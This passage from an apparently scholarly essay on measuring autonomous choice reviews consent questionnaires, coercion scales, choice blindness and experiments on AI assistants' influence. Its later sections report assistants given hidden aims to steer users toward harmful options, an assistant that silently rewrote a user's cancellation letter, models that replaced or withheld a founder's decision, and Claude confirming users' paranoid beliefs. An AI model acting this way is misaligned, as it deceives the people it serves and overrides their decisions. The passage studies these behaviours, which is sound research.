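Beauchamp helped develop one of these questionnaires, the Decision Making Control Instrument. Miller, Ittenbach and colleagues (2011), in *The Decision Making Control Instrument to Assess Voluntary Consent*, gave a 28-item draft to 219 parents at a large children's hospital. Each parent had decided about treatment or research for a seriously ill child within the previous ten days. The researchers cut the draft to nine items in three groups, which they called self-control, absence of control and others' control. The items cover, for example, whether the parent made the decision, felt powerless, or had the decision taken away by someone else. In *Using technology to increase reach and optimize consent experience*, a later study of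 people joining a genetics research program, participants answered the nine items on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The whole questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.83, and the three parts ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Internal consistency usually falls between 0 and 1, and is higher when people's answers to different items are more closely related. The knowledge and attitude parts of Marteau's measure had values of 0.68 and 0.78 in a later validation. A high value suggests that the items measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is. If a surgeon skillfully deceived every parent in the study, they might all agree that the decision was theirs, and their answers would still be consistent.

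As further evidence that the instrument works, Miller and colleagues report that its scores were related to parents' emotional state, trust and confidence in making decisions. It makes sense for a feeling of control to be related to these things, but the results also suggest that the scores may reflect the parents' situation rather than how others treated them. A parent whose child has leukemia may feel powerless because of the leukemia, even if the doctors explained everything patiently and would have accepted either answer. A patient may feel the same way when his surgeon truthfully tells him that he needs an operation to survive.

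The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale is simpler. Patients who have just entered a psychiatric hospital answer "true" or "false" to five statements: that they felt free to do what they wanted about coming in, that they chose to come in, that it was their idea, that they had a lot of control over whether they came in, and that they had more influence on the decision than anyone else. Each "false" adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 5. One companion scale covers threats and force, and another covers whether patients had a chance to give their opinion.

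*Perceived coercion in psychiatric hospital admission* (Golay, Semlali and colleagues, 2017) tested a French version on 152 patients in Lausanne. The five items had an internal consistency of 0.80. Forty-three patients answered twice, 2 to 14 days apart, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.76. Patients admitted involuntarily scored about one and a quarter standard deviations higher than voluntary patients.

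In Portugal, *Revisiting the psychometric properties of the McArthur admission experience survey* (Aluh, Azeredo-Lopes and colleagues, 2024) found a gap between involuntary and voluntary patients that was only about half as large relative to the spread of scores. Involuntary patients averaged 3.3 points out of 5 and voluntary patients 2.1, so voluntary patients denied, on average, two of the five statements about having been in charge.

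One explanation is that legal status is a poor guide to how freely a patient came in. A patient may sign herself in because a relative will otherwise call the police, and the scale should register that pressure. But it could also count persuasion as coercion. Suppose a doctor explains to a depressed man why a week in the hospital would help, and the man thinks it over and agrees. He would have to answer "false" to the statement that coming in was his idea, and perhaps also to the one about having the most influence. He would then score one or two points for perceived coercion, although his doctor only persuaded him. Researchers would need the companion scale on threats and force to distinguish his case from that of the woman whose relative would have called the police.

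Patients' answers about the same admission can also change over time. The Portuguese patients answered within a week of arriving and again before they left, on average about twelve days later. Their scores on all three scales had changed significantly, even though the event they were describing was over. The patients in Lausanne showed no systematic change over a similar interval. What happened on the ward may have altered how the Portuguese patients remembered coming in.

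### Nudges and the feeling of autonomy

A nudge is a way of presenting options that makes one choice more likely without removing any, like testing clinic patients for HIV unless they decline. Critics say nudges threaten autonomy. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (2021), Jonas Wachner, Marieke Adriaanse and Denise De Ridder investigated whether people feel that nudges threaten their autonomy.

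Researchers asked people online to volunteer for a longer version of a questionnaire. Some participants received a plain request, while others received one with a nudge, such as a preselected answer. In one experiment, participants imagined getting the request and predicted how autonomous they would feel. In others, they answered a real request and then rated how autonomous they had felt. People who imagined the preselected answer expected to feel less autonomous, but those who faced a real nudge did not report feeling less autonomous than those who received the plain request.

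This result is a useful warning against asking people to predict how an influence would feel, but it is much weaker evidence that nudges leave autonomy intact. Participants may have felt free because they were free, since declining took one click, or because they didn't notice the preselected answer influencing them. Their ratings would be the same in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with an endorsement test, telling participants afterwards what the nudge was for and whether it had changed how many people volunteered, and then asking them again.

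The same difficulty affects every scale of perceived control. It matters least for coercion, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. A patient is in a good position to know whether her brother threatened to throw her out unless she went to the hospital. But victims don't recognize lies and hidden manipulation when they work. The patient whose doctor lied about a drug's side effects would report full control over his decision, and so, probably, would a person who took a job after an AI assistant had left out the cost of housing. A high score for perceived coercion is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low score doesn't rule out a controlling influence.

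### Choice blindness

People can even be wrong about which option they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues demonstrated this with a card trick in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005).

The experimenter showed each of the 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face he or she found more attractive, and the experimenter then handed over the photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the face that the participant had rejected.

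Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the detection rate to no more than about a quarter. In the other cases, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen did not have. Their explanations for the swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the faces that were not swapped.

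A preference between two strangers' faces may be too trivial to remember. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg therefore tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and had them mark how far they agreed with a page of statements about principles and current controversies. A hidden flap of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the marks where they were. When the experimenter asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one.

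The trick can also change what people want. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues let participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants tended to pick the face they had earlier rejected but believed they had chosen.

These experiments are consistent with people's ordinary choices being their own. The participant chose the first face as freely as anyone chooses anything, and the researchers deceived her only afterwards. Some choices are also probably harder to swap. Carol, for example, would notice if a hospital told her, after her years of thought, that she had decided to keep both kidneys.

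They do show that a sincere and fluent defense of a choice is weak evidence that the person made it, or made it for the reasons they give. A participant given the wrong photograph would have agreed that the decision was hers, that nobody had influenced it and that she was happy with it. This is a serious problem for the endorsement test. Martin's parents needed years to train him to approve of his career, but Johansson and Hall produced something similar in a few seconds without persuasion.

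Self-report is still the best evidence about some things. Only the patient can say whether she felt afraid of her surgeon, and she is the obvious person to ask whether anyone threatened her. Asking her to explain an operation in her own words also tests her understanding directly, because her explanation can be checked against the facts. But she has no special knowledge of what caused her choice, so an interviewer who wants to find out should compare her account with other evidence, such as what the surgeon told her and what similar patients decided when they weren't told the same thing.

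### The value judgments in a test

Better evidence would still not settle how much ability or understanding is enough. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp argue that testing competence requires value judgments about which abilities matter, what level of each a person must reach, and how to test whether they reach it.

Whether a patient is judged competent can depend on which abilities a test covers. Some tests that Faden and Beauchamp found in the literature required only that a patient show a preference. Others required the patient to understand the information and appreciate their own situation. The most demanding required the patient to understand the procedure accurately, weigh its risks and benefits, and make a prudent decision. A psychiatric patient who pushes away a pill he dislikes would pass the first kind of test and might well fail the last.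 *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research* compares fifteen instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. All of them measure understanding, but only nine appear to cover all four of the abilities in the MacCAT-T. The patient who thinks the doctors have mixed up his file could therefore be competent according to one instrument and incompetent according to another.

Whoever writes a test of knowledge has to make a similar choice about which facts to include. Sprosen and colleagues mention a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. In a British study of leaflets on breast screening, experts wanted precise statistics and the public preferred simple explanations. Women who knew everything they considered relevant might fail a quiz written by those experts.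 Taylor's example of the brand-name medicine raised the same problem.

Faden and Beauchamp trace most disagreements over thresholds to two moral principles. People who put a patient's health first favor demanding tests, which let doctors overrule more refusals, while those who put respect for autonomy first favor lenient ones. Some proposals combine the two principles by raising the threshold as the stakes rise. A US presidential commission suggested requiring more ability when a decision could do a person more harm or good. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin applied a similar idea to children. He thinks adults should be readier to accept a child's agreement as competent than a child's refusal if a treatment has little risk and a large expected benefit.

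This may be a good policy for protecting children, but it is a strange way to measure an ability. The child who agrees and the child who refuses may understand the treatment equally well. Complicated decisions require more understanding than simple ones, but dangerous decisions are not always complicated. An adult who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion needs to understand only that he will probably die without it. An assessor who demands more understanding than that because he might die is weighing his welfare. She might reply that she wants better evidence of the same ability, since a mistake could lead to his death. That is a sounder reason for caution, but it would justify a second interview rather than a higher pass mark.

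The results depend on value judgments, but they are not arbitrary. Once assessors have settled on the abilities and the thresholds, whether a patient reaches them is a factual question, and the close agreement between MacCAT-T raters suggests that people can answer it reliably. Grisso and Appelbaum give their interview no pass mark or overall score. An assessor who finds a patient incompetent has to say which ability was lacking and why the patient needed more of it for this decision.

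## Experiments on choices made with an AI assistant

Questionnaires can only capture what people notice and remember about their own choices. In an experiment, researchers can observe the choices people make with an assistant's help and compare them with choices made without it.

Researchers can compare choices made with and without the assistant in two ways. They can give the assistant to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves, which gives the average influence effect. Or they can have each person decide alone, read the advice, and then decide again. Psychologists call the second design a judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the person deciding. It reveals more about individuals, although answering once can affect how someone answers again. Including a group that answers twice without advice would at least show how often people change their minds unprompted.

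### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, researchers usually report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first estimate toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose Leila is considering a job in another city and guesses that her rent there would be $100 a week higher. An assistant tells her $160, and she settles on $145. Her weight of advice is (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 45/60 = 0.75. The score would be 0 if she ignored the advice, 1 if she adopted it completely, and undefined if the advice matched her first estimate.

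*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), an early study of advice, found that people tended to give more weight to their own opinion than to the adviser's, which corresponds to a score below 0.5. Leila's score is therefore fairly high, but that isn't a bad sign in itself, because *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that using advice is strongly related to making better judgments.

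The score doesn't show why Leila changed her estimate. Suppose the assistant listed typical rents in three districts. Leila read the list, saw that one of the rents included a parking space she didn't need, and took $15 off the assistant's final figure of $160. Omar also started at $100, but he looked only at the final figure and took $15 off because he assumes that computers exaggerate. Both score 0.75, but only Leila could explain to a friend why the move would cost more than she had thought.

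Averaging scores across people loses more information. Himmelstein (2022) reanalyzed three studies of advice and found that the scores in each clustered around three values. An average of 0.5 might therefore come from a group in which half the people copied the advice and half ignored it.

Giving Leila and Omar bad advice could help tell them apart. If the assistant had mistakenly written $460, Leila would probably have noticed that it didn't fit the list of rents, while Omar might have written down $445.

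### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a measure for questions with a right answer. Participants answer, see an AI system's advice, and answer again. If the advice only confirms the first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, so the measure excludes those cases, which leaves four possible outcomes.

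| First answer | Advice | Person keeps first answer | Person adopts the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct switching |
| Right | Wrong | Correct resistance | Over-reliance |

Correct switching is the share of cases in the first row in which the person adopts the advice, and correct resistance is the share of cases in the second row in which they keep their own answer. Reporting only how often people end up with the right answer would combine the two rates. It would also miss a difference that Schemmer and colleagues consider ethically important, between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of an AI system's advice and a doctor who would have been wrong anyway.

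Suppose Omar takes a test in which his first answer is wrong and the assistant's is right on 20 questions. He switches to the assistant's answer on 16 of them, so his rate of correct switching is 0.8. On another 10 questions he is right and the assistant is wrong, but he keeps his answer on only 3, so his rate of correct resistance is 0.3. The two rates are most useful together because their sum shows how well he distinguishes good advice from bad. If someone adopts advice with probability *p* regardless of whether it is right, their correct switching will be about *p* and their correct resistance about 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. Omar's rates add up to 1.1, so he barely distinguishes good advice from bad, despite his high rate of correct switching.

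A total well above 1 is some evidence of understanding, because people usually need to know something about a question to spot a wrong answer. It isn't proof, because an assistant might sound less confident when it is wrong, and people could learn to notice that. Giving people reasons also doesn't guarantee that they will use them. Schemmer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which AI systems explained their advice. The explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong in some experiments, but led them to accept more wrong advice in others.

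These rates measure how well people use advice, not how autonomous they are. If an assistant is more accurate than its user on average and its mistakes are impossible to detect, the user will do best by always following it. A person who understood this and chose to defer to the assistant would score 1 for switching and 0 for resistance, the same as someone who copied its answers without thinking.

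Many decisions also have no right answer to score them against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and distinguishes agreeing with an AI adviser's decision from agreeing with its reasoning. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Studies measuring autonomy may therefore be wrong to exclude cases in which the assistant confirms what someone already thought. If Leila was inclined to take the job and the assistant agreed for a bad reason, she might have stopped thinking about it too soon.

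### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted wrong answers to puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

In their first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven such puzzles. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and briefly explain each answer.

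| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the assistant therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. Participants with the assistant were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong answers. The pattern persisted in two further experiments, in which Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, or paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

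When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time, but this figure overstates its influence. Participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they adopted that answer on about 42% of them. Yet their accuracy was only 14 points below that of people working alone. The planted mistake was probably the one people tend to make anyway, so in many cases the assistant's answer matched the one they would have given without it. Schemmer and colleagues would have excluded those cases, but Shaw and Nave could not identify them because they did not ask participants for an answer before the consultation.

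Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer without examining it. They contrast it with offloading, in which people deliberately give a tool part of the work and keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. The difference matters for the condition of understanding, but their results don't settle which happened. Some participants may have read the explanation, checked it and been misled. Others may have decided that a laboratory puzzle wasn't worth the effort and that an assistant would probably get it right. Asking people to justify each answer in their own words would have helped to separate these groups. If control requires pressure, the experiment has little bearing on freedom from control, because participants could ignore the assistant, and did so on nearly half the puzzles.

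### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined decisions in people's own lives. The researchers recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most spent twenty minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

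The first percentage includes people who would have done what the assistant advised anyway, so it doesn't show how many decisions the assistant changed. A man who already meant to see a doctor about his knee would count as following its advice if it told him to see one. Comparing him with the control group doesn't help, because those participants got advice on a different subject. To measure the influence effect, researchers would need another group with similar problems and no assistant, and would have to ask both groups what they did about their problems. Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is a hint that the assistant did more than confirm their plans. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, and they had only people's own reports of what they had done.

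The same trial included a more informative comparison, in which the researchers randomly gave some of the assistants personal information about the user, such as their answers to questions about the problem. The share of people following the advice was 77.7% with this information and 73.6% without it. Since the assignment was random, the information probably caused the difference. This would be a problem for autonomy only if the information made the advice harder to resist, and it could instead have made the advice more suitable.

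Luettgau and colleagues worry that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% still followed advice that would have serious consequences, be hard to undo or take a lot of time. Their trust may have been misplaced, or it may have been reasonable, because the advice was mostly sound. The researchers found that only 0.09% of the assistant's messages might be harmful, and they blocked those before anyone saw them.

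The trial mainly provides evidence about intention. Right after the conversation, people said whether they intended to follow the advice, and those who did were more likely to report later that they had followed it. The researchers also asked how concrete, safe and valuable the advice seemed, but they did not test whether people understood what following it would involve. A participant who left her job on the assistant's advice would count the same whether she could explain exactly what she was giving up or had not thought about it.

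Other evidence suggests that people do pay attention to an assistant's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding, because a bad argument for a moral conclusion may be much easier to recognize than an argument for a mistake people were already about to make.

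### Assistants with hidden aims

When an assistant secretly tries to steer its user, it threatens one condition of autonomous choice, freedom from control. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant read about three imaginary users who needed to buy something, such as a fitness tracker, or to deal with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each user had one good option and three harmful ones. The participant rated all four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

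A third of the design was a neutral assistant that tried to help. The second assistant had hidden instructions that awarded it points for steering people to a particular harmful option. The third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, people shifted toward a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. For purchases, the corresponding results were 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant, which would make the gap smaller but still more than 20 percentage points.)

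Most participants did not notice this. Among those who discussed purchases with the second assistant, 86.8% found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. A questionnaire about perceived control would have missed nearly all of them. This strongly supports the suspicion that people cannot report successful manipulation.

It is less clear from the experiment how the steering worked. One of the harmful purchases was a cheap product that was only available for pre-order and had few or no reviews. A participant who came to prefer it may have believed it was safe, which would be a failure of understanding. Or she may have known the risk and decided the low price was worth it because she was choosing for an imaginary buyer, with no real money at stake. Sabour and colleagues recorded participants' ratings but did not test what they believed about the product.

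Researchers at Google DeepMind used larger samples and gave participants something to lose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investments, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. A third then read cards that favored one side, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or make up information in the other half. Finally, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus worth about $3.

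In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the assistant's messages contained at least one of the manipulative tactics when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't. People who talked to either version of the assistant were more likely than the card readers to change their minds about the policy or agree to sign a petition, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The assistant had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on the choice of supplements, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

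Sabour and colleagues found that a list of tactics added little to the effect of a hidden aim, and Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that more manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. Checking an assistant only for manipulative messages, which is a process test, is therefore not enough to predict how many choices it will change. The counterfactual test can measure that number, but it does not show whether the assistant changed those choices by manipulation.

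Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's opinions. These appeals may have backfired, or the assistant may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

These studies also don't show how much of the influence was manipulation. The assistant would count as successful whether it persuaded a participant with accurate facts about farm subsidies or by frightening them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their outcome "persuasive efficacy". A short test of what people had learned about the policy would have helped separate the two cases. Telling some participants at the start which side the assistant had to argue for would also have helped, because this should weaken the effect of tricks more than the effect of honest reasons.

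### Changing the decision on the way to carrying it out

In all of these experiments, the assistant could affect what people decided. An assistant that performs tasks can also interfere after a person has made a decision and wants it carried out. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested this with 360 adults in the United States.

Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a startup. They worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors and sent the letter. Later in the story, the main investor pulled out most of its money. The participants then chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted everything the assistant wrote and randomly varied how it responded to this instruction.

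The assistant wrote the cancellation letter for 60 of the participants, and 53 of them sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and kept it pending, and did not point out the change. Fifty-two of these participants sent a letter, so the two groups completed the task at almost the same rate. But 45 of the 52 sent the suspension letter, and only seven had got the assistant to correct it. Participants in the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how far the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds.

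This experiment bears on intention more directly than the others. People who approve a letter without noticing what it does are like the patient who thought his consent form was for a scan. The full letter was in front of them, so they could have found out by reading it carefully.

Yang reports that 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The group with the honest assistant gives a reason for caution about taking this as proof that the letter went against their wishes. In that group, 26 of the 60 people said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment, although 53 had sent a cancellation. So at least 26 + 53 − 60 = 19 people sent a letter that didn't match their final answer, even though the assistant did exactly what it was told. Some may have regretted the withdrawal, and some may never have cared much about a decision in a made-up story.

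The other 34 people who sent the suspension letter said that they wanted to suspend. They may have noticed the change and liked it, or they may have read the letter only after sending it and mistaken its decision for their own, as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended opinions they had never given. Yang asked about intent only after people had sent the letter, so the answers can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment does show that 45 people sent a letter that departed from the instruction they had given a few minutes earlier.

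In three other groups, the assistant openly questioned or resisted the decision before writing anything. Between 47% and 60% of people in these groups sent a letter, compared with 88% of people with the obedient assistant, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. The share also fell to 61% in a group where the assistant only asked whether the person wanted to hear its opinion first, so an extra step, even without pressure, may be enough to stop many people from finishing a task.

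The hidden change was scripted, but real assistants do similar things. In another study, Yang had six AI models spend ten turns helping a founder plan to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of the 90 responses were emails that reported the decision unchanged. Another 36 emails replaced it with a pause or a delay, and the other 45 responses withheld the email or refused to write it.

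### Measuring choice, understanding and endorsement together

Sabour and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues, and Yang all told participants at the end what the assistant had been doing, but none reports asking them afterward whether they stood by their choices. This was a missed opportunity, because an experiment can apply the endorsement test only at the debriefing, and the question would have taken seconds.

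An experiment could combine this question with a test of understanding. Suppose participants can take their payment as $15 in cash or as a $20 gift card that expires after a week. Everyone can read the full terms. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Participants say which facts about a payment would matter to them, so that the later test covers facts they care about.
2. The researchers randomly divide them into three groups. One has only the written terms, another also has an assistant that explains both options fully, and the last has an assistant that praises the card and leaves out the expiry date.
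3. Participants choose.
4. Before they learn anything more, they explain in their own words what they have chosen and what will happen to it, and answer a few factual questions.
5. The researchers remind everyone of the expiry date and tell the last group that the assistant left it out on purpose. They ask whether participants stand by the choice and, separately, whether they accept the way the assistant advised them. Everyone can then change their payment.

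The choice has to come before the factual questions, and the open explanation should too, because a question about expiry dates would alert people to the omission. The people who had honest information need the same chance to switch, because some people will change their minds whenever someone asks them again.

Here are some invented results for 100 people in each group.

| | Terms only | Full explanation | Expiry left out |
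|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the card | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| Chose the card and knew that it expired | 34 | 38 | 20 |
| Changed from card to cash at the end | 4 | 3 | 30 |

The omission had an influence effect of 25 percentage points, the difference between 65% and 40%. It also damaged understanding, since 45 of the 65 people who chose the card did not know that it expired. But at least 15 of those 45 still preferred the card and kept it when they found out, though they might well have wanted to know earlier and may resent the assistant for hiding it.

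The last row also provides a check on whether people's endorsements are trustworthy. In the group with a full explanation, 3 of the 40 people who chose the card changed their minds anyway. At that rate, about 5 of the 65 in the other group would have done so too. That leaves about 25 who probably changed their minds because they learned about the omission, which agrees with the influence effect. If only 10 people in that group had switched, many of the others would probably have been defending a choice that the assistant had produced, and their endorsement would deserve less trust.

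Two additions would cover the remaining conditions better. To test intention, the assistant could fill in the payment form itself and sometimes select the wrong option, and some participants would have to confirm the selection before submitting the form. Yang suggests a similar follow-up. To test for control, the assistant could tell another group at the start that it earns a commission on gift cards. If far fewer people in that group chose the card than in the group that wasn't told, the influence had depended on hiding the motive.

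Choices about gift cards are a poor guide to how people decide whether to take a job in another city. People may think harder about a serious decision, or they may be more willing to let someone else make it. Researchers could not ethically hide the cost of housing from people who are about to move, but they could give everyone an honest assistant and vary only how much it explains before it makes a recommendation. They could then ask people what they understood and, some months later, whether they were content with how they had decided.

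## Ratings of conversations and of assistants' behaviour

Experiments show how people choose in situations researchers arrange, usually with little at stake. Researchers can study the decisions people bring to an assistant in their own lives by rating records of real conversations. They can also send the same test messages to many assistants and rate the replies.

### Disempowerment potential

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions.

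The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user values, so they mostly rated disempowerment *potential*, or how far a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They compare an assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and explains the illness. Every consultation has some potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest.

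There are three forms of potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could give the user a false picture of the world. Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. Action distortion potential arises when the user hands the assistant decisions or actions that involve the user's values.

A small AI model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on each form. For example, a user who asks whether to send an email now or tomorrow shows mild action distortion potential. One who asks what to do at every step of a job application shows moderate potential, and one who hands over major decisions in many areas of life shows severe potential.

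Ratings are also more severe when the stakes are higher. An assistant that goes along with a false belief gets a worse rating if the belief is about cancer treatment than if it is about coffee. Taking stakes into account helps to find dangerous conversations, but it mixes the user's welfare into a measure of autonomy. Competence tests do the same when they require more ability for riskier decisions.

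To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the forms of potential and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

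Fifty conversations are also too few to check the rarest ratings. Opus 4.5 rated about 1% of 110,000 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of ordinary conversations, those errors could account for the whole figure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### Rates and evidence

Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the paper's four authors when they wrote it, published a summary with approximate rates across all 1.5 million conversations.

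| Form of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential is rare, but at this rate a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The rates vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, according to the paper, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. It appeared in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

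Sharma and colleagues also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that the user's beliefs, judgments or actions had in fact gone wrong. Their evidence varies greatly among the three forms.

In reality distortion, the assistant usually agreed with what the user already suspected. Some users described a glitch or a coincidence as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The researchers found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 700. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of their new beliefs. Most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

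In the value-judgment cases, Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or that they must leave, and users tended to accept this without discussing what they wanted from a relationship. The researchers found no actualized cases in the December sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a case counted as actualized only if the user adopted a value from Claude and then disowned it in the same conversation. People may take years to regret a moral judgment, and they have little reason to go back and tell a chatbot.

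For actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked what to write to a romantic interest, received the exact words, and came back for the next message. In one group of conversations, Claude also told users to wait three or four hours before sending the message. Actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. In these, the user had typically sent a message that Claude wrote, regretted it, and said something like "it wasn't me".

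Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret an action may never go back and tell the assistant. But the figures could also include cases that don't belong. Under the guidelines for action distortion, a user's complaint that an email Claude wrote "backfired" counts as a sign that Claude caused an action the user regrets. Someone can regret how an email turned out and still think it said what they meant.

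### Approval ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues applied the same rating system to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, about 80% of this feedback was positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms.

Perhaps people like an assistant that agrees with them and tells them what to do, or perhaps these conversations helped them. Someone who struggles to write to his estranged brother, for example, may be grateful for a good draft. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

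In either case, a thumbs up is not endorsement, because users usually give it before they see the consequences and without knowing whether the assistant was merely agreeing with them. Conversations with actualized reality distortion also had above-average approval. Like the patient whose doctor lied to him about side effects, these users are satisfied because they don't know they have been misled.

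Approval fell below average when there were signs of actualized value judgment or action distortion. This follows largely from the definitions, though Anthropic presents it as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The guidelines count either distortion as actualized only if the user expresses regret or something similar, and people who regret what an assistant led them to do are likely to rate the conversation badly.

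In a further test, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. They scored the replies with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to rate replies by how people would judge them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. Training on such scores would therefore not reliably correct the problem, though it might not make it much worse.

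The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. People were discussing relationships and other personal topics more often, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics.

A change in who gives feedback might explain the rest. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations have potential to disempower and another 40 are complaints about errors. If the assistant improves and complaints fall to 20, those 5 conversations are now out of 80, and their share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

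### Outcomes, not capacities

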